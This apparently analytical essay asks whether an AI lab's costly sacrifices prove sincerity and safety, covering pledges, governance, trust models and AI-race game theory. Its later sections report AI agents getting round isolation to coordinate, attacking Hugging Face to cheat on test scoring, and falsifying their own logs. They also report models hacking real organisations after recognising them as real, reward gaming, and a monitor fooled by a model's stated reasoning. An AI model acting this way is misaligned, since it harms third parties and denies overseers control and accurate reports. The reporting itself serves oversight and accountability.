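A lab's later decisions don't recover money it has already given up. If Anthropic lost a chance at the consumer market by holding back Claude in 2022, nothing it did in 2026 can restore that chance. The delay is still evidence about the people who chose it, given what they knew and the finances they had then. Likewise, Google still gave up the Maven contract, even though it now works with the military.

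The exception is a lab that already expected to reverse its decision, because its original sacrifice was smaller than it looked. A company that gives up a contract for good loses more than one that plans to return when the protests fade. A reversal makes it somewhat more likely that the lab expected to reverse from the start, especially if it comes soon after the sacrifice.

A withdrawn pledge loses most of its value as evidence of a lab's sincerity, because that value depended on a forecast of what the lab would do, and the forecast was wrong. Anything the lab gave up to keep the pledge while it lasted still counts as evidence.

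The two effects can be far apart, as in the following example. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a lab is sincere, mainly because of its past sacrifices. The observer doesn't know how much competitive pressure the lab is under, and thinks mild and severe pressure are equally likely. The lab then drops an important pledge.

| Type of lab and pressure | Belief before | Chance of dropping the pledge | Belief after |
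|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, mild | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| Sincere, severe | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| Commercial, mild | 10% | 40% | 8% |
| Commercial, severe | 10% | 90% | 18% |

The reversal lowers the observer's confidence in the lab's pledges much more than confidence in its sincerity. The observer's probability that the lab is sincere falls only from 80% to 73%. But the observer now thinks the pressure is probably severe, and gives a similar new pledge a 27% chance of surviving, compared with 51% for the original pledge before the reversal.

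The result depends on the assumption that a sincere lab might drop its pledge under pressure. If a sincere lab would do so only 10% of the time, however severe the pressure, the observer's confidence in the lab's sincerity would fall to 38%. Secretly breaking a promise that demanded little damages a lab's reputation for sincerity much more than openly giving up one that demanded a lot.

The 27% also applies only to a similar pledge with a similar penalty. A lab can recover some credibility by making its next promise harder to abandon, for example by letting outsiders check it or by depositing money that it would lose if it broke the promise.

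### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's September 2026 essay was Anthropic's most prominent attempt at a new commitment after the RSP revision. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of models could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

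His plan had three steps. First, every leading AI company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

The other two steps depend on people outside Anthropic. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of cooperation between companies would be legally difficult without government support. An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that uncertainty about competition law already discourages labs from working together on safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that the heads of several rival companies endorsed the plan within hours, but that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed and Washington called it a hoax.

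A conditional promise costs nothing until others meet the condition. Even then, a shared slowdown costs the leading company much less than pausing alone, because its rivals cannot use the time to catch up. Amodei presented this as a benefit, writing that labs could do the work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The evaluators are better evidence of sincerity because they can raise the penalty for breaking other promises. Their job includes checking whether Anthropic follows its own commitments and reporting incidents, which a commercial lab with something to hide would not want. Amodei reported in November that they had started work. But by then the White House had recommended similar steps to the whole industry, so keeping the evaluators is a weaker signal than inviting them was.

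Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, added steps that Anthropic would take alone:

- It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.
- It was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security.
- It paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved.

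Parekh notes that Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments and not permanent commitments.

The earlier assumptions give a rough estimate of the cost of the six-week delay. At October's annual revenue rate of about $80bn, newer models would earn $7.4bn in six weeks. If the next launch slips by the full six weeks and Anthropic loses 10% to 25% of that revenue, the delay costs $0.7bn to $1.9bn, or 0.9% to 2.3% of a year's revenue. The pause in releases has no fixed end and could cost more.

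Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed in its S-1 a delay that also concerned the security of model weights. The two may be the same delay, in which case an observer should count it only once.

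Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. At a market value of $1.35tn, that is a gain of about $95bn, some 50 times the highest estimate of the lost revenue. The rise does not show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. Rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and investors may have liked the prospect of rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals. But a lab whose shares rose after it announced a delay would have less to fear from announcing another.

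The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants governments to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that such waits would give the world at most 84 extra days over six generations of models. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei answers that stopping alone would leave the technology to less careful developers or authoritarian states. He added in brackets that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". This is a unilateral promise, but it has no threshold and no outside judge, so it binds Anthropic less than the promise it withdrew in February.

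Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes a mixed record in which Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. The November steps fit that description. If a sincere lab would have taken them with probability 0.6 and a commercial lab with probability 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favor of sincerity. The steps do show that a lab can withdraw a promise to pause and still delay its next model nine months later.

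### Who can hold Anthropic to its word

The reliability of Anthropic's voluntary promises depends on the people who can change them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), that power is divided between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven founders.

The Trust's power to elect most of the board comes from a special share with no expiry date. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four of the Trust's five seats were filled in October. The trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also points out that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' support.

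New stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% share of the vote, and Lichtenberg explains that a founder can keep a say in how those votes are cast even after giving away 98% of their own stock. The special share that carries the votes lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share is voted in line with the public shareholders. So if a costly safety question came to a shareholder vote and the founders could not reach a majority, investors would decide it. Most such questions never reach shareholders, because executives and directors decide when to train and release models.

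The votes that protect the founders from investors do not force them to keep their promises. If the founders stop being sincere, ordinary shareholders cannot remove them. The Trust could resist through its directors, but nobody has yet seen it block a profitable decision on safety grounds.

Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the seven stakes at about $99bn before the share sale. By late November, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the pledged part alone at $112bn.

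If the founders keep the pledge, they have less to gain personally from higher profits. Each owns about 240 million shares, so a $1 rise in the share price makes a founder $240m richer, but only $48m richer after giving away 80%. They would still have a reason to want a high share price, because they would have more to donate. Even the fifth that each founder would keep was worth about $4bn at the offer price of $83.

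The prospectus describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. A founder who abandoned it would face embarrassment and perhaps anger from employees who had made similar plans, but could keep around $16bn. An irrevocable transfer to an independent charity would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, because the founder could not take the money back. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction as a company by putting about 5% of its shares, worth some $70bn at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. But the fund is Anthropic's own, so the strength of that signal depends on who controls the money and whether the company can take it back.

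## What sincere motives show about safety

If Anthropic's founders irrevocably gave away most of their shares, outsiders would learn a lot about what the founders want, but nothing new about whether Claude is safe. Even if a lab's sacrifices proved that it was sincere, officials and customers would still have to ask how much safer its sincerity makes its models.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

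Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to somebody else. They distinguish it from trustworthiness, which has three parts. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the trusting person believes the other party wants to do them good. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

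Costly acts are mainly evidence of benevolence and integrity. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it gave up sales partly to protect people who were not its customers, which suggests benevolence. Its refusal of the Pentagon's ultimatum suggests integrity, at least to someone who accepts the two principles Anthropic was defending. The Pentagon did not accept them, and concluded from the refusal that it could rely on Anthropic less.

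Neither decision shows that Anthropic can control its models. Building a model that found flaws in every major operating system took great technical ability, but that is weak evidence of the ability to keep the model within its instructions. In *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, Colquitt and Rodell applied the three-part model of trustworthiness to supervisors at work. Employees can judge a supervisor's ability from daily contact, but most people who depend on an AI lab have no such contact with it.

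Suppose a sincere lab has a 60% chance of keeping a dangerous model under control and a commercial lab has a 40% chance. If evidence about a lab's motives raises an observer's confidence that it is sincere from 50% to 80%, the observer's estimate of the chance of control should rise only from 50% to 56%. A new technique that added 15 percentage points for either type of lab would raise that estimate more than the evidence about motives did. Also, a sincere lab is defined only as one that would give up some profit for safety, which may not be enough.

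### What sincerity makes more likely

A sincere lab should take more precautions in places outsiders never see, such as the training process. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several. In February, the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But this account dates from August, when Anthropic was under pressure to show it was careful. A lab with purely commercial motives would also have wanted to fix many of these faults, because a model that learns to cheat is a worse product.

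Sincerity should also make a lab more candid. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with critical reviews by its own staff and by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and assessed whether Anthropic's reasons for its redactions were sound. Candid reports let outsiders correct for a lab's failures, but only if the lab has noticed them.

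A sincere lab should also be more willing to join a coordinated slowdown. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop developing a technology that might end both firms' profits for good. Neither firm is sure that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. In a version where stopping is worthwhile only if the other firm stops too, low trust always leads to a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A sincere lab therefore has to convince its rivals as well as the public, and costly signals can help it do so.

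The same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that firms find it easier to slow down if they count society's losses as well as their own. But in their model, firms that care only about profit also slow down if the risk is high enough, so joining a slowdown doesn't prove that a lab is sincere. A slowdown is harder to sustain when a lab can hide its latest capabilities for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Inspections would reduce that problem whatever the lab's motives.

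### A race between careful teams

Competition can make even careful developers cut safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

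Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. All the teams have the same enmity, and all want to avoid a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

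s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1 under three assumptions about what the teams know, using the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
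|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra information increases the danger in every row, because a team has more reason to take risks when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

Sincere beliefs could raise or lower a lab's enmity. A lab that thinks a disaster would be far worse than losing has low enmity. For example, if it values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −9, its enmity on the model's scale is 0.1. But a lab that believes its rivals would misuse powerful AI has an enmity close to 1, and will cut safety to beat them.

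In a small extension of the model, one team is unusually careful, and most of the benefit comes from its rival believing that it is. The two-team case starts with a 50% chance of disaster, and one team then insists on complete safety. If its rival doesn't realise this and stays at s = 0.5, the careful team wins only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only to 44%. If the rival does realise it, its best response is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. The careful team then wins a third of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 12%.

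The model is much simpler than the real industry. It has a single winner, and each team chooses its level of safety once, whereas AI labs release new systems every few months and watch each other closely. There is some experimental evidence that people respond to competition in this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. Unsafe development earned players more immediately and moved them ahead faster, but raised their risk of a setback. People were more likely to choose it after their opponent had. They also tended to choose it when they were behind, though that result was less robust. Both findings came from exploratory analysis, after the data did not support the planned hypotheses about levels of risk and players' attitudes to it.

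### Losing control in 2026

Labs that want to control their models may not know how. The clearest evidence comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what its agents had done, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another during a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts.

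OpenAI had nothing to gain from the attack, so the attack is weak evidence about whether the company is sincere. It is much stronger evidence about the company's ability, because OpenAI failed to keep the agents apart or stop them for several days.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets inside a closed environment, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that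 ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. In a fuller assessment published in September, the company wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested its models in a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

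Anthropic discovered these failures in July and August. It had worked hard on security and better training that spring but had mostly overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A similar gap affected the ASL-3 safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. Anthropic had accepted the cost of the classifiers for its customers but left them off for a large group of contractors. It disclosed the gap in its own risk report, which is evidence of candour, but for 11 months it had believed a control was in place when it was not.

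A defender of Anthropic could reply that nobody has complete techniques yet, and that a sincere lab will look for its failures and fix them faster. Some evidence supports this. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had coordinated, hidden evidence or pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. But 30% is still a high rate for an action the lab never wants to happen. A sincere lab that cannot lower the rate could hold its models back, though in the racing model this becomes hard when a rival is close behind.

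### Errors in a lab's own favour

Even a lab with good techniques has to judge how much danger justifies using them, and sincere people disagree widely about this. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity between 10% and 25%. Someone equally sincere who put it at 0.1% would accept far fewer delays, and someone who put it at 50% might refuse to build the technology at all. Anthropic can reply that it works with the most advanced models every day and sees evidence outsiders don't. But that advantage may shrink. The company warned in its S-1 that it could lose visibility into its own operations because its models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research.

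Judgements can also lean towards what suits the lab. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It contrasted them with OpenAI's and took some comfort that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. In repeated runs the newest model usually carried on, which suggested that its earlier decision to stop may have been luck.

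The July reading may have been an honest mistake made in a hurry, but it was also the more flattering reading. Anthropic's correction is evidence of integrity, because a commercial lab could have left the first version uncorrected. Integrity is still not enough, because the public had a sincere but overly favourable account for about six weeks.

A sincere lab can reduce this bias by asking people with different interests to check its reasoning. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and letting employees share confidential information with METR's investigators.

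### Faster rivals and later leaders

A careful lab can make the world less safe by causing others to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build human-level AI makes opponents more likely to race too. The rumours about Claude that reached OpenAI in 2022 may be an example. In the racing model, adding a third team no less careful than the first two raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, if enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows any team's capability.

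Amodei replies with his "race to the top" argument, and adds that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. This reply is weaker if the careful lab sets the pace, as Anthropic has for part of 2026, than if other developers would have advanced almost as fast anyway. Even a completely sincere lab can be wrong about which of these situations it is in.

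Evidence of sincerity also goes out of date, because the people who made the sacrifice may leave, lose control or come to want different things as their company grows. Anthropic's governance makes a change of leadership less likely, but it doesn't stop current leaders from changing their aims.

### Is sincerity the wrong test?

A more basic objection is that sincerity could itself be dangerous. In *Moral AI, Gated Access*, a critical essay on Anthropic, Kim writes that "sincerity is the wrong test". Kim accepts that Anthropic may truly want safer AI and that restricting a model may be the right decision, but argues that moral language makes the public more willing to let one company decide who gets powerful technology and on what terms.

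Project Glasswing is Kim's main example. Vulnerable software affects people everywhere, but Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Those left out still faced the danger and had little say in the choice. The restriction also partly failed. Kim cites press reports from April 2026 that a small group of unauthorised users had accessed the model, and that Anthropic was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor.

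The objection is stronger when a lab is sure of its own virtue. A cynical executive who wants control over a powerful technology may stop when pursuing it becomes unprofitable or unpopular, but someone who believes that control is necessary to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to continue even then. Thompson has much the same worry about Anthropic's leaders. In the racing model, such a lab has an enmity close to 1.

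The usual reply is that somebody will build powerful AI, and an insincere developer would be worse. A sincere lab is probably the better choice between two with the same abilities and power, because no set of rules can cover every decision made inside a company. But if people respond to a lab's sincerity by giving it more power or checking it less, it could do more harm than a commercial lab that they watched closely.

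Kim proposes tracking a company's public choices instead of its motives. Outsiders can see these choices, but the choices alone don't reveal what the company will do next or what it does in private. Sincerity therefore helps predict a lab's conduct where rules don't apply and outsiders can't observe it, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much power the lab should have.

### Evidence about safety itself

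Outside auditors can test a lab's ability directly if they are free to look where they want. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight and transparency. METR's work at OpenAI shows why the terms matter. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, which did not cover how well its safeguards worked or whether the break-in was part of a broader pattern. It could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. METR acknowledged that, while negotiating the wording, it had considered the risk of discouraging labs from inviting investigators, but it stood by its conclusions.

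Incident records show how often controls fail in practice. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants labs to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Comparing labs' totals would be misleading without knowing how hard each lab had looked. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it kept searching, so a lab that never searched would have fewer incidents on record.

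Records kept by outsiders can also include harms that a company has no reason to report. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort instead of results. His own register of 103 AI risks, drawn from investigations, court cases, the press and technical reports, includes who was harmed, which a prospectus written for shareholders mostly leaves out. He suggests that Anthropic publish a second document on the risks its products pose to everyone else.

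Alignment tests measure the models themselves. The fall from 80% to 30% in the Mythos 5 simulation is more informative about safety than how much a lab loses from any delay, because it compares how different models behave in the same situation. The evidence is still imperfect, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, and they might behave differently in a real one. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's stated reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Results are more convincing when outsiders can repeat them, and Anthropic helped by publishing the full transcript of that incident.

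Enforceable duties matter because they apply to labs whether their motives are sincere or commercial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that these work over the long term. It also warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to less cautious competitors. A duty that binds every developer removes some of that disadvantage. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report serious incidents, although its penalties are small. Amodei wants governments to require every frontier lab to accept embedded evaluators, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss those supervisors, but for now Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation. METR's separate inquiry into the four incidents was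 initially due to last eight weeks, and any extension needed Anthropic's agreement.
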